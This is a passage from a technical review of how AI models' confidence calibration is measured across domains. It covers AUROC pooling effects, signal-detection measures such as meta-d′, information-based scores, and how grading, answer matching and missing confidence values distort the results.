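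$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p-q|}{4a(1-a)}$$

A model could be right 70% of the time in each of two domains, with confidence that always equals its chance of being right, and still have different AUROCs. If half the questions in the first domain have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 50% chance, the AUROC is 0.74. If the chances in the second domain are 75% and 65%, the AUROC is 0.56. It is lower in the second domain because the questions are closer in difficulty, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

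A change in accuracy can also change which errors remain. In his Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli found that AUROC rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The older model had answered 321 questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. The newer model answered 83% of these correctly and was hardly less confident on the rest, so most of the improvement came from correcting confident mistakes.

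From Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, AUROC also rose clearly, from 0.708 to 0.798, but unlike in the first pair, this was mainly because the newer model was less confident in its wrong answers. It corrected only 35% of the 80 such questions, but mean confidence on those it still got wrong fell from 89 to 81.

### Pairs within a domain and pairs between domains

A benchmark with several domains can have one AUROC per domain or a single AUROC for all the answers together, called a pooled AUROC. Pooling adds pairs in which the right answer comes from one domain and the wrong answer from another. Let domain d have R_d right answers and W_d wrong ones, with totals R and W. The share of pairs that lie within a single domain is

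$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_d R_d W_d}{R\,W}$$

Every pair is either within a domain or between two domains, so the pooled value is a weighted average of the two kinds:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Across both domains, Model B has 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Its AUROC is 0.74 on the 4,000 pairs within a domain and 0.78 on the 5,600 that compare a familiar question with an unfamiliar one. The pooled AUROC is 0.76, and more than half of it comes from the cross-domain pairs.

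The between-domain part of AUROC can outweigh the within-domain part. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in an easy domain and 100 in a hard one, and gets 90 and 20 right, respectively. One method of assigning confidence gives 0.9 to every answer in the easy domain and 0.2 to every answer in the hard one. Another method, applied to the same answers, gives high confidence to 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones in each domain.

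| Confidence depends on | AUROC, easy domain | AUROC, hard domain | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| The answer only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first method scores well ahead when the domains are pooled, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either domain. Three-quarters of the pairs compare answers from different domains, and nearly all of those pair a right answer from the easy domain with a wrong one from the hard domain.

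That is fair to the second method if an operator receives a mixed stream of questions and sends the least confident answers to a person, because knowing which domain is hard helps with that job. But the operator could get the same benefit from a list of the model's accuracy in each domain, without asking the model for its confidence. Pooled AUROC also doesn't measure whether the model can tell its good physics answers from its bad ones.

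Published comparisons show the effect. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence methods on four sets of questions about audio, images and combinations of the two. Accuracy ranged from about 0.4 on one set to over 0.8 on another. One method measures how spread out the sampled answers are, and another measures how closely the reasoning steps match the audio and images. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the first method had the higher pooled AUROC (0.637 against 0.612), but the second had the higher unweighted average across the four sets (0.610 against 0.602). The second gap is small enough to be noise, so it is safer to conclude only that the first method's clear pooled lead disappears in the average.

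Pooling also obscured a failure on audio questions. With the same model, agreement among sampled answers had a pooled AUROC of 0.599, but its AUROC was 0.723 on image questions and 0.451 on audio questions. Wrong answers to audio questions therefore tended to have slightly more agreement than right ones. Ghinassi and colleagues use the unweighted average as their main summary for this reason. It removes all between-set pairs, but it gives a set of 250 questions the same weight as one of 1,480.

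### The same problem between questions

The split into two kinds of pairs works equally well for questions instead of domains, provided the model answers each question many times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times and the second once. Every answer to the first question has a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the second has a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC for each question separately is 0.5.

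They then ran five open reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate science questions. They measured certainty as the gap in log-probability between the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token, averaged over the whole response. About 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC (0.799) was nearly the same as the AUROC on those pairs (0.801). On pairs from the same question, AUROC was only 0.583. Someone who saw only the pooled value might use this signal to choose the best of several answers to one question, where it does little better than chance.

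Part of that contrast comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to rank and contribute no pairs of right and wrong responses to the same question. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, the signal scored 0.666 for ranking questions by accuracy, and its AUROC within a question averaged 0.615. The confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

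*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports a starker case. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its solution will be correct. After only four tokens of the solution, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. He then applied it to 22 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each. Within a problem, its AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is no better than chance. The probe had detected which problem the model was working on. Bulut later found early signs of failure within three of the 22 problems, so information about individual attempts is sometimes present.

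He also measured how well problem difficulty alone separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. For each of 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, he used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem as the confidence score. This score uses no information from the solution itself, and it reached an AUROC of 0.873.

Most benchmarks for stated confidence ask each question once, so even an AUROC from a single domain only compares answers to different questions. A model can score well by stating lower confidence on harder questions, even if it can't detect errors in its answers. To test for error detection without repeated sampling, Bulut recommends comparison with a baseline that uses only the question. In his test with two small models, such a baseline had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the solution raised it to 0.85, with an interval for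 the gain of −0.05 to +0.17.

### Easy domains have too few errors

AUROC is the share of right answers that have higher confidence than a given wrong answer, averaged over all the wrong answers, with ties counted as half. In a domain with 230 right answers and 20 wrong ones, it is an average of only 20 numbers, and having many right answers does little to reduce its sampling error.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation for this uncertainty in 1982. For a domain of 250 questions and a true AUROC of 0.75, it gives a 95% margin of about ±0.06 with 125 errors, ±0.09 with 20 errors and ±0.17 with 5. The most accurate models therefore have the least certain AUROCs. Adding easy questions narrows the margin very little, because they add few errors.

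On some tests, the newest models make too few errors for AUROC to be usable. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports it only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers. On a set of specialty-training exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each made fewer than five mistakes, so the paper reports no AUROC for them on that set.

### Six groups of subjects in the Metacognitive Profile Atlas

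The Atlas is the broadest comparison of AUROC between domains. In March and April 2026, Cacioli gave 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 without step-by-step reasoning. The figures here exclude confidence values that the software filled in itself.

| Subjects | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
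|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom ranks in this table are stable, but the middle ranks are not. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, applied subjects ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, applied subjects did significantly better than every group except factual recall, and no other difference between two groups was significant.

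Results for single models are much weaker. The 33 models and six groups make 198 combinations, with a median of 20 errors each. Twenty-eight combinations have fewer than ten errors, and one has two. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's six AUROCs in one half with those in the other. The median correlation was 0.16, so a model's best and worst subjects in one half barely predict those in the other. AUROC over all subjects together was far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.87 across models.

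A few differences between domains are too large to dismiss as sampling noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485 in natural science, and the two intervals are far from overlapping. You can't see this difference in the model's overall AUROC of 0.712. GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.539 in formal reasoning is more typical. Its interval runs from 0.452 to 0.631, so the model's confidence could be either useless or mildly useful for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

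Low accuracy doesn't explain low AUROC here in any simple way. Applied subjects have the lowest average accuracy of the six groups, and within models, the correlation between a group's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.01. Cacioli hypothesizes that questions in law, medicine or accounting often depend on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while a formal problem can lead through plausible steps to a wrong answer. A wider mix of easy and hard questions in the applied group would produce the same result, according to the formula for a model whose confidence equals its chance of being correct on each question.

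Subjects in the same group had AUROCs no more alike across models than subjects in different groups. At the level of single subjects, the applied ones no longer had a significant advantage. The finding is about these six groups of MMLU questions, and it doesn't establish that models judge themselves well on applied knowledge in general.

A model's AUROC in the Atlas also does not predict its AUROC when it is asked in a different way. Twenty of the 33 models were also tested separately in a format that let them keep or withdraw each answer. For these 20 models, the rank correlation between AUROC on that test and AUROC in the Atlas was 0.00.

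### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Psychologists encountered the problem of task difficulty long before language models existed. When people find a task easy, their confidence tends to separate their right answers from their wrong ones better, even if they are no better at judging their own performance. The usual correction comes from signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative.

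The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence x. For negative sentences x follows a normal distribution with one mean, for positive sentences a normal distribution with a higher mean, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "positive" when x is above some boundary. The distance between the two means is called d′ (d-prime), and it measures how well the observer can do the task. Two observed rates are enough to estimate it:

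$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences called positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences called positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. An observer with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far x lies from the boundary. If d′ is large, most right answers lie far from the boundary, while the few wrong ones come from evidence that strayed just across it. Confidence then separates them well. If d′ is small, right and wrong answers both crowd around the boundary. These are the results for an ideal observer who has no leaning toward either option and a fine-grained confidence scale:

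| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.66 is the best possible result on the hardest of these tasks but a poor one on the easiest. This is consistent with AUROC's invariance, because a change in d′ changes the confidence distributions of both right and wrong answers.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers estimate it by fitting the signal detection model to the full pattern of ratings. If an observer has a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings are only as good as an ideal observer's would be at a d′ of 1, its meta-d′ is 1 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives between the answer and the rating.

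*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. After each judgment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Task | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
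|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
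| Mistral | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Across the nine rows, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. Neither GPT-5's nor DeepSeek's ratio differed significantly between tasks, although DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57. The ratio suggests that DeepSeek uses about 70% of the available evidence on both tasks but has less evidence on the second, where it has to spot a missing word. AUROC alone would suggest that DeepSeek loses most of its ability to judge itself on that task.

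In one comparison, DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean picked this pair to illustrate the danger of comparing AUROC across tasks, and the two results differ in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly led to the same conclusions.

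Task difficulty may not be the only reason AUROC follows d′ so closely. The models used the full five-point scale only on the positive-or-negative task. On the missing-word task, Mistral used just two levels for almost all its ratings, which creates many ties. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and a fine-grained scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64, well above the 0.55 in the table. The ratio corrects partly for this use of the scale, because the fit estimates where the observer places the cut-offs between ratings.

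The ratio assumes normal distributions with equal spread, and recent work in psychology has found that it isn't fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency to be confident. It also needs a lot of data. For the easiest task, where d′ was above 3, Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences per model. An unbiased observer with that d′ would make about 1,000 errors on those sentences, compared with 20 in a typical combination in the Atlas.

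### Open-ended questions have no two-way choice

A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has no boundary between two options, no hit rate and no false-alarm rate. A researcher can still apply the method by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, but Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* why this fails. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and any remaining differences between models reflect unequal spread in the two distributions. He had used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the study and dropped it. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling answers as right and wrong may break the method's assumptions, but they still prefer meta-d′ where the task is a true two-way choice.

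Cacioli's replacement, which he takes from the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, asks how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If a model has accuracy a, the entropy of correctness is

$$H(z) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0 when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The information that confidence carries, I(z; c), is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains within each group of answers with the same confidence. Dividing by H(z) gives a score between 0 and 1:

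$$\text{normalised information} = \frac{I(z;c)}{H(z)}$$

Model B's results follow from its accuracy at each confidence value.

| Model B | Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of correctness | 0.722 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Entropy left once confidence is known | 0.475 bits | 0.890 bits |
| Information | 0.247 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Normalised information | 0.34 | 0.08 |

Model B's confidence removes about a third of the uncertainty in the familiar domain and a twelfth in the unfamiliar one. Model A scores 0 in both. Model B's normalised information therefore falls by about three-quarters between the two domains, while the amount by which its AUROC exceeds chance halves, from 0.34 to 0.17.

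Dividing by the entropy does not remove the effect of accuracy. If Model B assigned confidence to correct and incorrect answers as it does in the familiar domain, its normalised information would be 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.40, 0.34 at 0.80 and 0.27 at 0.95, while its AUROC would stay at 0.84. Lower accuracy therefore does not explain the fall in normalised information to 0.08 in the unfamiliar domain, since by itself it would have raised the score slightly.

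The measure also does not distinguish between higher confidence in right answers and higher confidence in wrong ones. A model that gave 0.1 to every right answer and 0.9 to every wrong one would score a perfect 1, even though its AUROC would be 0. Like ECE, the measure requires dividing answers into groups and is biased upward in small samples. With 250 answers in eight groups, confidence unrelated to correctness would score about 0.02 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 92%. Cacioli estimates this bias by shuffling the confidences among the answers 2,000 times, then subtracts it from the score.

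He applied the measure to four small open models from 2024. He took each model's confidence to be the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. The values here are from after he rescored the answers, which changed the order of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalised information, TriviaQA | Normalised information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
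| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Normalised information ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both question sets, so the more elaborate measure did not change which models looked better. More accurate models did not tend to rank higher on either measure. The rank correlation between accuracy and normalised information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, but with only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of a pattern.

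Cacioli also varied accuracy within each model by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. Accuracy fell in all four models. Normalised information changed by less than 0.03 in three of them, but by about 0.10 in the base version of Llama 3.

As a practical test, he accepted only the more confident half of each model's answers. Accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the base Llama, 24.4 for the instruct version and 17.4 for Gemma 2, and the gains across all four models ranked in the same order as normalised information. That match partly reflects how much each model could gain. Perfect confidence would have raised accuracy by 47.8 points for the base Llama, 41.6 for the instruct version and 37.3 for Gemma 2. The instruct version achieved the largest share of its possible gain, at 59%, compared with 55% for the base version and 47% for Gemma 2.

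Science and technology had the lowest normalised information of any domain in all four models, from 0.079 for Gemma 2 to 0.256 for the base Llama. Popular culture had the highest in three of them. Natural science also ranked near the bottom in the Atlas, which tested other models, using multiple-choice questions and stated confidence. This agreement makes it less likely that the low science results come from a peculiarity of one test, but neither study shows whether models are worse at judging their own answers in science or whether the science questions vary less in difficulty.

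## How answers are matched, parsed and counted as right or wrong

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all assume that answers have been correctly labeled right or wrong. A program extracts the answer and the confidence from the model's response, and a grader decides whether the answer is right. Errors in both steps are more common in some domains than in others, so they can cause part of the measured difference in calibration between domains.

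### Option letters and exact strings

On multiple-choice questions, the program extracts an option letter from the response and compares it with the correct one. Most errors occur during extraction. In the Metacognitive Profile Atlas, Cacioli's parser searched for "Answer:" followed by a letter and otherwise took the first standalone letter from A to D. This fallback would score a response that began "A careful reading favours C" as A. The parser used the fallback for 42 of about 47,000 responses, and spot checks found that it had extracted the intended letters, but 28 of the 42 responses came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

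Graders usually mark a response that names no option as wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) warns that this can make grades depend on response length, even when the grading rule otherwise ignores it. The problem is most likely in mathematics and science, where a model may reason until it hits its length limit without choosing an option. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses six search patterns, sends the responses they miss to a language model, and records which method produced each verdict, so readers can see how many answers the patterns alone would have missed.

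For open questions, the strictest rule is exact match, which ignores capital letters and similar details but otherwise requires the answer and the reference to be identical. It rejects x² + 2x + 1, for example, when the reference is (x + 1)², and full sentences almost never match. When Kim and Kang switched from a looser rule to exact match in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, average accuracy on three question sets fell by 10.6 percentage points. They left out a fourth set, TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are mostly sentences, because exact-match accuracy there was below 5%.

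### Lists of accepted answers

A list of aliases lets exact match accept several names for the same thing, but only the names on the list. Some lists in the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark lacked valid synonyms, which its developers discovered when many models gave the same unlisted answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the grader marked 81% of a set of answers right with several references per question and 74% with one. With one reference, the calibration error of the confidence method fell by about half, to 0.03, probably because the method had learned from answers graded against a single reference.

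Reference answers can be wrong or out of date. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) audited the reference lists for 52 general-knowledge questions and found 11 partly wrong. One question asked for a river's source and its end, but the reference gave only the end. Outdated references are especially likely for questions about politics and sport. If a list still names last year's champion, an answer naming the current one is marked wrong.

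Containment matching accepts any answer that contains the reference, which helps with long answers. But it also accepts "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is "Edward Hopper" (an example from *Not One Belief*, 2026). That study's matcher also accepts an answer contained in the reference, so "Roosevelt" would match "Theodore Roosevelt" even if the model meant Franklin.

### Similarity scores

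A grader can also measure how many words the answer and the reference share. The usual score is token F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{words in common}}{\text{words in answer}+\text{words in reference}}$$

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* counts an answer as right if its word-overlap score against the reference is at least 0.8. If the reference is "Treaty of Paris in 1783", the wrong answer "Treaty of Paris in 1763" passes with a score of 0.8 because four of its five words match. The right answer "1783 treaty" scores 0.57 and fails. Such errors are likely in history, law and medicine, where one date, name or dose can decide whether an answer is right.

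The same study grades open-ended answers to TruthfulQA by finding the listed option that shares the most words with the answer and checking whether that option is correct. Each question has seven options on average, about three of them correct, so choosing an option at random scores about 0.45, compared with 0.25 on a four-option exam.

Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of words. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the grader accepts the answer if its embedding is close enough to the reference's. This handles paraphrases well, but it can accept an answer that contradicts the reference, because "the drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" can have very similar embeddings. The risk is greatest when the answer is just the direction of an effect, as it often is in medicine and economics. Some similarity scores also depend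 on the answer's length, which can distort AUROC if the confidence measure depends on length too.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read the question, the references and the answer and decide whether the answer is right. It handles paraphrases and long answers better, but a judge given only the references can mark a right answer wrong if the references omit it. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that a dataset labelled wrong but their own annotators found factually right. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given facts retrieved from other sources scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

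The instructions given to judges also affect which answers count as correct. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of three judges from different companies, but tells them to accept only differences in capital letters, hyphens and spacing. These judges should therefore reject correct synonyms much as exact match does.

Mathematical proofs are harder to grade because a valid proof need not resemble the reference. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven judge models with human experts on university-level proofs, and one judge approved nearly three-quarters of the logically flawed ones. The bias also varied by branch of mathematics. In complex analysis, the human experts were more lenient than the judge models. Comparing two branches could therefore be unfair even with the same judge and prompt.

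Feng and colleagues measured the errors of eight existing graders and their own, FactForm, on five systems' answers to general-knowledge questions. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the average credit that each grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones. For graders that give only 0 or 1, these averages are the miss rate and the false-pass rate.

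| Grader | Credit denied to right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| PEDANTS (trained matcher) | 0.164 | 0.318 |
| BEM (trained matcher) | 0.153 | 0.395 |
| Language model, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Language model, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
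| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

Word-matching rules are mainly too strict, while the two trained matchers, which learn to recognise equivalent answers, are mainly too lenient. Exact match missed 82% of the right answers here but only 42% in an earlier test by the same team. The earlier prompt asked for a concise answer, which may explain much of the difference. Because a grader's miss rate varies between tests, a researcher can't simply look it up and correct for it.

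FactForm searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer can't influence which evidence it finds. A language model then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score. FactForm's advantage over the yes-or-no judge comes from right answers that the references had missed, but the judge made fewer errors on answers that the dataset's labels marked right. FactForm found no conclusive evidence for 212 of 998 questions, and this would probably happen more often in subjects that Wikipedia covers thinly.

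### Different rules for different question sets

Studies that cover several domains often need several graders. Yang and colleagues used five question sets:

| Question set | Content | Grading rule |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | Exact match against a list of aliases |
| FreshQA | Factual questions | Language model as judge |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | Option letter |
| MMLU-Pro | Computer science, chemistry and physics | Option letter |
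| LiveBench | Reasoning | Rule-based matching |

Each choice is reasonable for its question set, but a model may look more overconfident on TriviaQA than on FreshQA because an alias list rejected right answers that a judge would have accepted. Yang and colleagues mainly compare two models on the same question set, where the same rule applies to both. That helps, but the rule can still suit one model's style of answering better than the other's.

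### How rescoring changed a ranking

In Cacioli's question-answering study of four small open models, an answer's style could determine whether it was marked correct. The original grader accepted an answer if it matched an alias exactly or if the two strings were at least 85% similar, character by character. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, a model that writes "Canberra" gets full credit, but one that writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is marked wrong because the full sentence is only about 36% similar to "Canberra".

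Cacioli checked the grader against 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, largely because some models wrote longer answers than others. He then added a containment rule, which accepts an answer if it contains all the words of an alias, in order and without a break. Agreement with the human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but the rule had a 1.4% false-positive rate.

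The table shows the TriviaQA results before and after the correction. Normalised information is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the model's confidence removes.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normalised information before | Normalised information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.428 | 0.478 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.427 | 0.560 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
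| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 0.543 | 0.584 | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Before the correction, Mistral appeared to be the least accurate model and to have the most informative confidence. The correction didn't change any model's answers or confidences, but it raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13.3 points and moved it from first to third of four in normalised information. On the other question set, Natural Questions, Mistral fell from first to last.

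Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792. This suggests that Mistral tended to have lower confidence in the right answers the old grader rejected than in those it accepted, so the grader's mistakes had inflated the earlier AUROC.

The study's main finding, that more accurate models had less informative confidence, did not hold after the correction. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness had been −1.00, but it weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. The correction also changed the subject where Gemma's confidence was least informative from geography to science and technology, the same as for the other three models.

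The new labels still contain errors. Cacioli had people check another 630 responses from seven models, and 18.4% of the answers that the corrected grader rejected were right. If that rate applied to Mistral, its true accuracy would be about another 8 points higher. The rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so he advises caution about small differences in how the models rank.

### When matching also sets the confidence

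When confidence is measured as agreement among repeated samples, a program has to identify which samples give the same answer. An error in this matching can change both the confidence and the correctness label.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, writing "JFK" five times, "John F. Kennedy" three times and "Dwight Eisenhower" twice, and the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy". A program that compares exact strings chooses "JFK" as the most common answer, gives it a confidence of 0.5 and marks it wrong. If the program instead counts both names for Kennedy as one answer, the confidence rises to 0.8 and the answer is marked right. But looser matching can also overstate agreement, for example by counting Theodore and Franklin Roosevelt as one answer.

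*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide which answers match. Its method, Sem-ECE, draws 50 answers to each question, groups those that mean the same, and uses the size of the largest group as the confidence. GPT-5.4 is also one of the five models tested, so it groups its own answers as well as those of the other four.

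Even with perfect grouping, the largest group's share tends to be too high. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, one of them will usually come up more than 25 times in 50 samples by chance, so the larger group's expected share is about 0.56. A second version of Sem-ECE avoids this by picking the most common answer in one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half, where the expected share in this example is 0.5.

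Across the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets, the held-out version had a lower ECE than the same-sample version in all 15 and a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12. For GPT-5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, ECE was 0.680 for stated confidence, 0.470 for the same-sample version and 0.452 for the held-out version. In that case, changing the source of confidence reduced ECE by 0.210, while holding out samples reduced it by only a further 0.018.

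A lower ECE here doesn't always mean a better estimate. The held-out version gives lower confidence, which reduces ECE whenever a model is overconfident. Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that for questions where the model's top answer has a modest lead over the runner-up, the held-out version has the lower ECE but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement of 0.835 but an accuracy of 0.482. The ECE of its stated confidence was lower than either version of Sem-ECE.

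### Which answer the confidence describes

The confidence and the correctness label have to refer to the same answer. It is easy to mismatch them when using token probabilities, because a program can compute a probability for any string, including the reference. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and assigns it a high probability, but the reference is "Canberra". If a researcher pairs the model's low probability for "Canberra" with the "wrong" label for "Sydney", a high-confidence error is recorded as a low-confidence error.

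Kim and Kang measured how average token confidence changes when it is read from the reference answer instead of the model's own answer. The size of the error depends heavily on the prompt. Confidence fell by 0.458 under a prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, but by only 0.048 when the text before the answer was just the question.

Stated confidence also depends on the answer's wording. For TriviaQA questions, Kim and Kang gave the models a correct answer in either the dataset's main form or the first alias on its list. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form. The main form matched the models' own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the first alias, so familiar wording may explain the difference. A domain with many alternative names could therefore get lower confidence scores when researchers supply the answers.

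Leftover formatting can become part of the answer too. Kim and Kang's parser left asterisks in 342 of Ministral 3 8B's 3,837 answers and included them when computing token probability. In *Not One Belief*, some Llama answers ran straight into a marker for the next speaker's turn, and the matcher missed those answers. Removing the marker and everything after it changed 9% to 19% of the labels in that part of the data.

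### Missing confidences

When a parser can't find a confidence, it has to drop the answer or fill in a value. The Atlas parser filled in 50 out of 100. It did this for 985 responses, 980 of them from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. The first version of Cacioli's paper reported an AUROC of 0.530 for this model and described the result as a distinct kind of failure. Without the filled-in values, the AUROC was 0.800.

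A rough calculation shows why the effect was so large. About 65% of the model's responses had a filled-in 50, and accuracy was almost the same with and without them. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, there is a 43% chance that both have a filled-in value, which makes a tie. There is a 23% chance that only the wrong answer has one. If the model's real confidences were all above 50, the right answer wins these pairs. It loses the 23% in which only the right answer has one. Only 12% of pairs compare two real confidences. The expected AUROC is therefore

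$$0.43\times 0.5+0.23\times 1+0.23\times 0+0.12\times 0.80\approx 0.54$$

This is close to the 0.530 that Cacioli first reported. He could identify the filled-in values because the model never stated 50 itself. A stated 50 would have looked the same in the data as a filled-in one.

Removing the filled-in values doesn't fully fix the comparison between domains. The share of missing confidences ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the remaining answers aren't a random sample. Each domain had only 65 to 102 answers left, and the 95% interval for AUROC in formal reasoning ran from 0.128 to 0.918.

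Wang, Xiao and colleagues fill in a missing stated confidence as 1.0. On a test as hard as Humanity's Last Exam, where the five models got 5% to 21% right, this makes stated confidence look worse than it was, by an amount that depends on how often parsing failed. Kim and Kang's parser falls back on the first number between 0 and 1 in the response and drops the response if there is none. They repeated their main analysis without the 331 fallback values, a simple check that any study of this kind can run, and got almost the same result.

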